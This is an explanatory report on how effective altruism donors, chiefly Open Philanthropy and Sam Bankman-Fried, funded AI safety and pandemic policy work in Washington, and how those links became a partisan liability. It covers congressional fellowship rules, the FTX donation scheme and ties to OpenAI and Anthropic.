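# Effective altruism funding links as a partisan liability for AI safety in Washington

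## Effective altruism, its main AI funder and how private money reaches Congress

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes AI safety, which here means work and policy aimed at preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI, as distinct from bias, privacy or copyright. Donors from the movement paid for much of the early AI safety work in Washington. Opponents first criticized this funding as billionaire influence and later as a Democratic project. The Trump administration joined the criticism in September 2026. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes a Defense Department post that read "Americanism, not effective altruism".

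### From malaria nets to AI

In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) dates the movement from that founding. *Inside effective altruism*, a critical profile published by MIT Technology Review in 2022, traces its ideas further back, to the utilitarianism of the philosopher Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom's studies of threats to humanity, and early AI research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. AI was therefore among the movement's concerns well before it received a large share of the money.

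Providing mosquito nets was effective altruism's standard early cause. GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to the movement, calculated that the over $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medication in 2021 saved more than 36,000 lives, or about $5,200 a life.

The argument for moving from malaria nets to AI rests on counting future lives. If distance should not reduce the value of a life, an effective altruist may ask why time should. People who accept this reasoning and put the long-run future first call themselves longtermists. Suppose a trillion people are still to be born and $187 million of research lowers the chance of losing them all by one in ten million. The expected gain is 100,000 lives, nearly three times what the nets achieved. But that result depends on the one-in-ten-million figure, which nobody can measure, whereas researchers can check malaria deaths. Timnit Gebru,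 an AI ethics researcher, told MIT Technology Review that it was "very strange" to reason from doing the most good to working on artificial general intelligence while people starve.

Another, simpler argument for AI safety is that if very powerful systems arrive within a few years, a catastrophe would harm people alive now. It doesn't depend on the trillions of people who might live in the future. Many people who hold this view have never had anything to do with effective altruism.

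### Open Philanthropy and its money

The movement's main AI funder was Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it wanted to advise many more donors besides Tuna and Moskovitz, whom it had by then helped to give away over $4 billion. Some of that money went to work on malaria vaccines, farm animals and looser zoning.

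Coefficient Giving's AI work dates from 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously. This neglect was part of the appeal, because the organisation ranks causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little funding they already receive, and how much additional funding would help. It can estimate results per dollar for causes such as lead poisoning, but it acknowledges that formal estimates help less with catastrophic risks, where it relies more on qualitative comparison. In practice, a small staff uses its judgement to decide where a great deal of AI money goes.

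By 2022 Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to "potential risks from advanced AI", according to MIT Technology Review. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field). It expects more than $1 billion for 2026, of which August accounted for $352 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its 2025 total for all causes at just over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

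These sums cover more than work in Washington. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will do alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Coefficient Giving provides no separate figure for policy work, though it recently hired Caleb Watney to lead that work in Washington.

Open Philanthropy maintained that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed. That may well be true of the details, but its decade of grants to reduce catastrophic risk implies that it thought the risk was worth spending money to reduce.

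### How a nonprofit can pay someone in a government office

Privately paid fellows enter federal agencies and Congress under separate rules, which press accounts sometimes merge. Politico (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the investigation that made the funding a public issue, cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the basis for fellows in both. But in the U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States*, "Federal agency" covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and a short list of legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. The list does not include the House, the Senate or their members' offices. The government's personnel office may add "similar agencies", but a senator's own staff would be an odd fit. The relevant rules for fellows in Congress are its own ethics rules.

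In the executive branch, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from nonprofits. A nonprofit qualifies if one of its principal functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. The borrowing agency checks this from the nonprofit's bylaws, articles of incorporation and tax letter. The person must already have held a career position at the nonprofit for 90 days. The agency, the nonprofit and the person then sign an agreement for up to two years, which they can extend by up to two more. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) sets out these terms in *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006).

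Guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, lets the parties decide whether the agency pays all, some or none of the cost, so a nonprofit can pay the whole salary of someone doing federal work. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the borrowed employee, who may not take part in matters where the home organisation has a financial interest.

The House generally bans private funding of its official business. According to the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a House commission concluded in 1977 that private companies and other outside parties should not pay for such business, and called for a "wall" between official and private funds. Fellowships are an exception. A House office may take a fellow paid by an outside sponsor if the programme mainly serves the fellow's own education and gives no undue advantage to special interests.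 The office must not assign duties that bring the sponsor any direct or indirect benefit. For example, the Ethics Committee says a drug company's scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee, provided she does not work on legislation that will directly benefit the company.

In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a programme is primarily educational. Guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) expressly includes people with foundation fellowships in its definition of a fellow. Unlike the House, the Senate also requires the supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship, every quarter and at the end (Rule 41, U.S. Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*).

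These arrangements are common. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists nearly a hundred programmes, including those of the American Nuclear Society, the Congressional Progressive Caucus Center and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit at the centre of Politico's story. Offices welcome the help because it is free and because House offices employed about 3,000 fewer people in 2015 than in 1979.

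Enforcement has been poor. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog that sponsors fellows itself, reviewed 442 Senate reports from 2016 to 2018 for *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* and found that about 14 percent did not name the source of the income. Of 230 Senate placements over a decade through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, only 30 percent had both required forms on file. The American Nuclear Society paid $60,000 to one fellow who worked on an energy bill that the society endorsed, though POGO alleged only an apparent conflict of interest. These figures are old, and compliance may have improved since. The more lasting gap is that fellowship programmes need not disclose their funders.

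Another difficulty is that the rules were written for commercial sponsors. A foundation that wants Congress to worry about AI catastrophe earns no money when a fellow writes a memo on the subject, and the rules leave open whether it has benefited. Tim Stretton of POGO told Politico that fellows should stay off any issue on which their funder has specific policy interests. Applied strictly, that standard would keep the Geological Society of America's fellow from working on many geology issues.

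### An invented fellow

In a hypothetical case, a foundation that worries about AI gives a nonprofit $2 million for a year's class of technology fellows. The nonprofit advertises the fellowships, interviews applicants and picks Ellen Pruitt, a chip engineer, then trains her for a few weeks in how Congress works. She looks for an office herself. Programmes differ on this, but the American Political Science Association's *Congressional Fellowship Placements* describes a long-running one in which fellows interview with offices and choose their own placement.

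A senator on the Commerce Committee takes Pruitt on, and she signs an agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. About five weeks in, the office files the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), a public form that lists her hours, her pay (say, $95,000 a year) and the name and address of her sponsor, the nonprofit. The foundation's name does not appear on the form, and no rule requires it to.

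By spring the fellow is drafting questions for a hearing on AI licences. The foundation chose to fund a nonprofit whose fellows work on AI, but it did not choose the senator or the hearing, and nobody at the foundation has ever spoken to her. Without the grant, another aide would have written those questions, or perhaps nobody would have.

If she had worked in a House office, there would have been no public form, and she could not have had House business cards. At the Commerce Department, she would first have had to spend 90 days on the nonprofit's staff. After a year, the senator hires her and the Senate starts paying her salary.

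### Think tanks, lobbying and election money

A think-tank grant pays a research institute to study a subject and does not place anyone inside government. The institute hires the researchers, publishes the reports and sends people to testify. Grants can be broad or narrow. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million from Open Philanthropy ahead of its 2019 launch, Politico reported, and the centre says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. A 2020 grant to the Center for a New American Security went specifically to one researcher, Paul Scharre.

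Lobbying is paid contact with officials on behalf of a client or employer to shape legislation or other government decisions. Above certain thresholds, lobbyists must register and file public reports. Pruitt's questions count as the senator's work, so no lobbying report would mention them, which is a large part of what bothers critics of fellowships.

Election money moves through different channels. The law caps campaign contributions to candidates and puts larger donors' names on the public record. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. "Dark money" is political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors. Charities may not support candidates, and Senate staff may not handle federal campaign funds, except for a few aides whom each senator designates. The same rules apply to full-time fellows.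 Still, one rich person can use several of these channels at once, as the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried did in 2022, and the public understandably confuses them.

### What a link can show

A grant shows that the funder wanted certain work done, and it gives the recipient a reason to keep the funder happy, especially when one donor supplies most of the budget. It does not show that money changed anyone's mind, because funders tend to pick people who already agree with them. Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, complained to MIT Technology Review that the field's few key funders select, knowingly or not, for ideas that resonate with their own. Such selection can skew a whole debate even if no researcher changes a conclusion to please a funder. To prove that a grant changed a recipient's views, a critic would need something like written instructions or a change of position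 after the recipient got the money.

A salary is a closer tie, because without it the person might not be working in a congressional office. Senior staff there normally direct the person's work, whoever pays the salary.

A funder who invests in an AI company can profit from AI policy. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the AI company Anthropic in 2021 and told Politico that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. That weakens the suspicion of personal greed, though his philanthropy would still be richer if Anthropic did well. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023, which gave him a vote and inside knowledge. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company.

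Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and is a former roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A marriage like this is a good reason for someone to step aside from a grant decision, and the people involved are likely to know one another's views, but it isn't evidence about what a bill contains. Belonging to the same movement is a weaker tie still, and often hard to establish. Scribner notes that neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, although *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

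### Influence and party

Critics of these links make two charges, which need different evidence: that the money buys influence over policy, perhaps to the advantage of the leading AI companies, and that this influence serves the Democratic Party.

Politico's 2023 investigation was only about influence, not partisanship. The critics in it feared that Congress would neglect bias, privacy and copyright. The four senators it named as having Horizon fellows were two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal. A funder can get both parties to listen, and a strongly partisan one can spend heavily without influencing anything. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. That makes the charge of partisanship easy to believe, but testing it requires looking at where the fellows and campaign donations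 went.

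## 2020 to 2022: Sam Bankman-Fried's political donations and the collapse of FTX

Most of the campaign money Sam Bankman-Fried gave under his own name went to Democrats. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and was the most famous person to practise "earning to give", in which an effective altruist makes as much money as possible to donate it. Before FTX, he worked briefly as director of development at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's hub.

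Bankman-Fried became a major donor in 2020, when he gave $5.2 million towards electing Joe Biden. *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* (VanderHart, 2022) ranked that amount second among Biden's supporters. Gifts to candidates are capped, so nearly all of it must have gone through outside groups. *Sam Bankman-Fried donated over $40 million in the 2022 election cycle* (CBS News) found that he and Nishad Singh, FTX's director of engineering, gave a combined $6 million in 2020 to Future Forward, a super PAC that backed Biden.

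Bankman-Fried reported $39.9 million in political contributions for 2021 and 2022, according to Roll Call. Only George Soros gave more to Democratic causes over those two years, Stars and Stripes reported.

| Money | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Support for Biden, 2020 | $5.2 million | VanderHart |
| All contributions in his own name, 2021 and 2022 | $39.9 million | Roll Call |
| Of which: to Protect Our Future, a super PAC | $27 million | CBS News |
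| Of which: to the two main Democratic congressional super PACs | $7 million | Stars and Stripes |
| Protect Our Future's spending for 19 Democratic House candidates | $24.2 million | CBS News |

The last row shows what Protect Our Future spent out of the money it had raised, so it shouldn't be added to the rows above. The super PACs in the table received about 85 percent of the donations Bankman-Fried reported. The rest went to party committees, voter-turnout groups and more than 60 federal candidates, some of them Republicans.

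Protect Our Future launched in January 2022, promising to support candidates who took pandemic planning seriously. Bankman-Fried supplied 95 percent of its funds, and its leaders described it as committed to the principles of effective altruism. It spent mostly in Democratic primaries. Bankman-Fried said on a podcast that a donor with an opinion can make a difference in primaries because they attract little money. In a safe seat, primary spending can affect which Democrat goes to Congress, but it does little to help the party against Republicans. His $7 million for the congressional super PACs, which exist to win majorities, is better evidence of partisanship than the larger sum he gave Protect Our Future.

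### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Protect Our Future spent more on Carrick Flynn than on any other candidate. Flynn, 35, grew up poor in rural Oregon, won a scholarship, went to Yale Law School and worked as a researcher at Oxford and Georgetown. He had studied the risks and benefits of AI at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then an affiliate of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He had worked on pandemics since 2015 and helped write a prevention plan that became part of a White House proposal. Congress cut the plan from the 2021 infrastructure bill, and Flynn told VanderHart that this was a key reason he was running for Congress in Oregon's new 6th district.

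Effective altruists promoted Flynn early. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had been Flynn's boss at Oxford and now made biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote a post on the movement's forum titled "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)". He argued that readers should give if they thought a Flynn victory would do more good than $50 million of donations, a standard he considered easy to meet given how much Congress spends. By late April the campaign had raised $830,000, most of it from outside Oregon.

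Bankman-Fried's super PAC had by then spent more than $7 million on Flynn, more than all the other Democrats in the race had raised or lent themselves. Its spending eventually reached $10.5 million, according to The Economist's *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so*, which called the contest the most expensive House primary of the cycle to that point. Grisales reported for NPR that total spending in the race exceeded $18 million.

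The advertisements presented Flynn as a friend to seniors and a creator of jobs. Pandemics were well down the list of issues on his website. Flynn said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried and could only guess at his reasons: "I think they just want this bio[security] thing as a win." One rival, the Intel engineer Matt West, filed a complaint alleging that the campaign had given the super PAC special access to stock footage, which would have been illegal coordination. Flynn's campaign denied the allegation.

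Local Democrats mostly kept quiet about their irritation until 11 April, when they learned that House Majority PAC, the super PAC close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, had bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn. The PAC rarely takes sides in primaries, and six of the other candidates condemned the decision in a joint statement. Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, was supporting state representative Andrea Salinas and objected that party leaders were propping up her opponent. Loretta Smith, another candidate and a Black former county commissioner, accused the leadership of taking Black voters for granted. Gustavo Guerrero, vice chairman of the Yamhill County Democrats, hadn't picked a candidate but told The Hill that the intervention was "absolutely undermining the voters" (*Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon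 House contest*).

House Majority PAC replied that backing Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority but did not explain why. Flynn's rivals suspected a trade in which the PAC would help Flynn and Bankman-Fried would help the PAC. Filings show that Bankman-Fried gave the PAC $6 million during the cycle. The donation is consistent with a trade, but also with a rich donor wanting Democrats to like him, and no document recording a bargain has become public.

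Salinas won the primary on 17 May with about twice as many votes as Flynn, and she won the seat in November. BOLD PAC had spent about $1 million on her, a tenth of what Protect Our Future spent on Flynn.

Effective altruists drew different lessons from Flynn's defeat. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, a post-mortem on one of their forums, listed his recent return to Oregon, unfavourable press coverage and the BOLD PAC money among the causes. Its mostly practical advice was that a future candidate should prepare years ahead, hold local office first and get to know the local party. Another forum post, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, argued that a movement with its own politicians could not stay politically neutral, because American parties are coalitions and an effective altruist in Congress would have to vote on every bill. The second post better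 anticipated the partisan attacks of later years.

### The Republican money

After FTX failed, Bankman-Fried said in an interview that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats. "All my Republican donations were dark," he said, explaining that he saw reporters as "super liberal" and hadn't wanted a fight with them. He thought he might have been the second- or third-biggest Republican donor of the cycle.

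Evidence from Sam Bankman-Fried's trial showed that he wired $10 million in August 2022 to One Nation, a nonprofit with ties to Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader. Ryan Salame, co-chief executive of FTX's Bahamian company, sent it another $5.5 million. In *Mitch McConnell-tied dark money group bolstered by millions from FTX fraudsters*, the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington compared the trial evidence with One Nation's tax filing, which lists contributions in exactly those amounts without naming the donors.

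Salame also made large public donations. CBS News counted $24.5 million, mostly to Republicans. That total included $13 million to American Dream Federal Action, which spent $12.2 million supporting candidates such as Katie Britt of Alabama and Rodney Davis of Illinois. It also included $4.5 million to the two main Republican congressional super PACs, which received another $1.75 million from FTX's American parent company.

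Bankman-Fried gave openly, within the legal limit, to a few Republicans, including Senators Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, so his claim that all his Republican donations were hidden was wrong. Whether his giving to the two parties was "roughly equal" depends on whose gifts count as his. If Salame's do, the known Republican total is about $42 million. The same method also counts Singh, who gave more than $12 million, largely to Democratic groups, and brings the Democratic total to about $52 million. If only Bankman-Fried's own gifts count, the $10 million to One Nation is most of the known Republican money, and his claim of rough equality is far from true.

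There was also at least talk of undisclosed money for Democrats. Prosecutors showed the jury a chat from 1 November 2022 in which Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe discussed an urgent dark-money transfer. The Chronicle reported the exchange in *FTX chatted about $500,000 in 'dark money' support after Sen. Murray fundraiser*. A spokesman for Patty Murray, the Democratic senator from Washington state, said no individual's contributions ever influence legislation she writes or supports.

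Nobody has published a complete count by party. FTX's bankruptcy lawyers put its political spending at $93 million. According to CryptoSlate, a list of Bankman-Fried's donations that became public at his trial totaled $119 million. He, Salame and Singh together reported about $76 million for the cycle. Some of the difference may be state-level or earlier giving, and some is certainly dark money.

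### One executive facing left, one facing right

FTX collapsed in November 2022 after a news site published what looked like Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that the firm depended on a digital token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX didn't have it, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Reuters reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) that Bankman-Fried had stolen $8 billion.

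Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022. Prosecutors charged him with eight counts, including conspiracy to break campaign finance law. They described the donations in detail in a *Superseding Indictment* (2023), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York that February. They wrote that Bankman-Fried wanted neither a reputation as a "left-leaning partisan" nor any public link to Republicans, so he used two colleagues, labeled CC-1 and CC-2, as straw donors, people who give in their own names with someone else's money. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX straw donors made tens of millions of dollars*, Schwartz (2023) used donation records to match CC-1 to Singh and thought CC-2 was probably Salame. Salame's later guilty plea confirmed that he was CC-2.

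Singh was the left-leaning donor, and Salame, who was openly conservative, was the right-leaning one. From about March 2022, the group arranged donations in a self-deleting Signal chat called "Donation Processing". Alameda, whose accounts held FTX customers' deposits, wired money to an executive's personal account, and the money then went quickly to a campaign. The campaign named the executive as the donor in its report to the Federal Election Commission. Alameda recorded its transfers as loans or expenses, although the "loans" had no interest, collateral or paperwork.

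Singh had little to do with many of the donations made in his name. He testified that Salame had access to Singh's bank account (Fortune, 2023). Employees at Guarding Against Pandemics, Gabe Bankman-Fried's advocacy group, would ask in a chat for a donation to a particular campaign, and Salame would wire the money. Singh got an email asking him to confirm donations above a certain amount.

Shortly before the 2022 midterms, Bankman-Fried had an employee change the name on a $107,000 gift to the New York Democrats from his own to Singh's. On another occasion, a political consultant asked Singh to give at least $1 million to an LGBTQ group's super PAC, telling him that being the "center left face of our spending" would mean giving to a lot of "woke" causes "for transactional purposes". Singh was uncomfortable but gave $1.1 million, which went into Vermont's Democratic House primary, where Becca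 Balint was running against Molly Gray. More than a year later, the Vermont newspaper Seven Days was still reporting on resentment about the spending.

Prosecutors counted more than 300 unlawful contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, that the men had made through straw donors or with corporate funds. In dozens of cases, using a straw donor let Bankman-Fried exceed the limit on gifts to a candidate he had already supported. According to the indictment, the contributions were meant to raise his standing in Washington and win support for legislation that would help FTX or his "personal agenda", including on crypto regulation.

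No jury ruled on the campaign finance count against Bankman-Fried. The Bahamas had not included it when it extradited him, and in July 2023 prosecutors told the judge they would not pursue it at the October trial, Newsday reported. A few weeks later they filed a new indictment that made the donations part of the remaining fraud case, alleging that he had spent over $100 million of customers' money on politics (Blockworks, *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*). The jury therefore heard about the donations as one use of the stolen money.

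A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and money laundering, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. An appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in June 2026, days after he applied for a presidential pardon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). He has since asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Law360 reported in *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

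Salame pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and to a money-transmitting offence. He was sentenced to 90 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*). Singh pleaded guilty to six counts. In 2024 prosecutors also brought campaign finance charges against Salame's girlfriend, Michelle Bond, which Fortune (2024) took as a sign that more cases might follow.

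A court convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding customers, investors and lenders, not of making illegal political donations. His donation scheme funded both Democrats and Republicans. Damian Williams, the U.S. attorney who brought the case, said the scheme's aim was "to buy bipartisan influence".

### Pandemics, crypto and AI

Bankman-Fried's stated political cause was preventing pandemics. Prosecutors stressed crypto regulation, and he may well have had both motives. AI hardly came up. *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* found no occasion on which a voter or journalist had asked Flynn about one of the movement's priorities, and biosecurity was the only one that came up in the race at all. Flynn had worked on AI, and effective altruists group pandemics and AI together as catastrophic risks, so his supporters may have hoped he would eventually take an interest in AI as a congressman.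 But he wanted to stop the next pandemic, and the $10 million of advertising for him was about jobs and seniors, not AI regulation.

Bankman-Fried's money reached AI through other routes, the first of which was charity. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. By late June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million. Pandemics and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million, and effective altruism received $34 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy had directed $260 million to AI risk by 2022.

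The fund made grants quickly, partly because it let other people choose them. It gave more than a hundred "regrantors" budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, usually approved their proposals within 72 hours, and kept the list of regrantors private. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants.

Much of this money paid for research and training. *ftx grants*, a database of the fund's awards, lists $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit, and $490,000 for a summer programme called ML Safety Scholars. In one entry, the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, was to get $1 million for a researcher and an assistant to work on AI policy and skilled immigration for three years. This is a funding link of the same kind as Open Philanthropy's think-tank grants, though much smaller than the largest of them.

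Bankman-Fried also invested $500 million in Anthropic when the company was worth $3.4 billion, according to Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024). The investment was 25 times as large as the AI grants. Bitcoinist put the stake at 8 percent, less than Axios' figures imply, presumably because later investors had diluted it. The money came from FTX and Alameda, and prosecutors said customers' deposits had helped pay for his venture investments.

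In 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate agreed to sell most of its Anthropic stake for $884 million. The biggest buyer, at nearly $500 million, was a company with ties to Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala, and the trading firm Jane Street took almost $100 million, as Blockworks reported in *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. A little over two months later the estate sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million. Altogether it recovered about $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what Bankman-Fried had paid.

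White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, notes that the proceeds helped substantially to repay FTX's customers. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that FTX had always been solvent, and the judges replied that any rise in the value of the assets he bought made no difference to the fraud. FTX has had no shares in Anthropic since 2024, but his name came up again when critics attacked Anthropic in 2026.

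### Returned donations

CoinDesk found that about one in three members of Congress had received direct donations from FTX's leading executives. After Bankman-Fried's arrest, most of the campaigns that had taken money directly from him told CBS News that they had given it away or soon would. Senator Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat, gave the $5,800 she had received to a Planned Parenthood affiliate, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York gave hers to a Bronx nonprofit. Collins and Cassidy promised to give theirs to charity or a suitable cause. Maxwell Frost, a newly elected Florida Democrat whom Protect Our Future had supported, wrote that he rejected "stolen money" and had never asked for the donation.

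These gestures cost candidates little, because each could return at most a few thousand dollars. Protect Our Future had already spent its millions on advertising. A cheque to Planned Parenthood also did nothing for the people who had lost their savings. The team running FTX's bankruptcy wanted candidates, committees and charities to pay the money back to the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023).

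It is harder to say how much the collapse hurt effective altruism in Washington, as distinct from Bankman-Fried and crypto. Schwartz wrote that FTX's bankruptcy left "a massive vacuum of influence" in Congress, but he was writing about crypto legislation. None of the politicians' statements that CBS News collected mentions effective altruism, pandemics or AI. The politicians were getting rid of a fraudster's money, and would probably have done so whatever he believed.

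Bankman-Fried had told reporters that effective altruism was why he wanted to be rich, and his super PAC had said it followed the same principles. After FTX collapsed, he was the most familiar example for any reporter or opponent explaining the movement to a congressional office, and he was later convicted of fraud. The collapse also ended the Future Fund, which left AI safety groups more dependent on Open Philanthropy and therefore on Dustin Moskovitz, himself a large Democratic donor.

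## October 2023: Reports on Open Philanthropy-funded fellows in Congress and federal agencies

On 13 October 2023, eleven months after FTX's bankruptcy, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a little-known nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022.

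The placements mattered because Congress was deciding how to regulate AI. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on three senators for this work: Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was promoting a plan with the Republican Josh Hawley to license advanced AI developers. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

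### How the fellowship began

Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, described its origins in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). After a doctorate in political science, he spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, then joined the team that launched Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. While hiring for CSET, he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. They were risky to hire, and he knew of very few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try out a fellowship and to house it, because Zwetsloot had no charity of his own.

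When Open Philanthropy advertised the fellowship on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021, it said it wanted more people working where US policy met its own "longtermism-motivated work", especially on AI and biosecurity. In January 2022 it set aside $2,869,940 for the first class of 15, or about $191,000 a fellow including the cost of running the programme. According to Open Philanthropy's grant record, ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, one in Heinrich's office and one on a Senate Commerce subcommittee. Rounds, Young, Blumenthal and the House Science Committee are not on that list, so most of the congressional placements that worried Politico's sources came after the first class.

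CSET received far more money than the fellows did. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million at the start and another $42 million in 2021, for a total of $97 million, more than thirty times the first fellowship grant. Politico described CSET as funded almost entirely by Open Philanthropy. A CSET spokesperson called Open Philanthropy its largest donor and pointed out that some CSET researchers stress the harms AI already does. Zwetsloot came from CSET, and one of the first 15 fellows went there. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, went on to the Biden White House and then to run the RAND Corporation, another Open Philanthropy grantee.

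A week after Bordelon's article, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. She also described several new groups, not all of which depended on that money. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did, indirectly, through the think tank Rethink Priorities. But Eric Gastfriend said he was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself, and Daniel Colson's Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance. Gastfriend had co-founded Harvard's effective altruism student group, and Colson had helped start such groups at other colleges. Colson was by then trying to distance himself from the movement, whose reputation had suffered after Sam Bankman-Fried's arrest.

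### Links to OpenAI and Anthropic

Politico based its case on Open Philanthropy's strong opinions and on the ties that the foundation, its donors and its staff had to two companies Congress was considering regulating.

| Kind of link | Company | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy gave $30 million over three years from 2017 |
| Investment | OpenAI's chief executive | Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Dustin Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016 |
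| Investment | Anthropic | Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in 2021 |
| Board seat | OpenAI | Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined the board as part of the 2017 grant |
| Board seat | Anthropic | Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was one of four directors in 2023 |
| Shared director | OpenAI | Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana |
| Trusteeship | Anthropic | Matheny joined the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 |
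| Family and friendship | Anthropic | Karnofsky is married to its president and once shared a home with its chief executive |
| Earlier work | OpenAI | Zwetsloot and Blumenthal's fellow had both worked there |

These ties differ considerably in the financial return or influence they could bring. The 2017 grant earned Open Philanthropy no money. Mike Levine, its spokesperson, told Politico that the grant was for work on AI safety and was "not an equity investment". His description was accurate but incomplete. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the money as general support and the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety work. The grant therefore gave Open Philanthropy a say in how the company was run. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was the clearest financial interest in the table, and he had promised any returns to his philanthropy.

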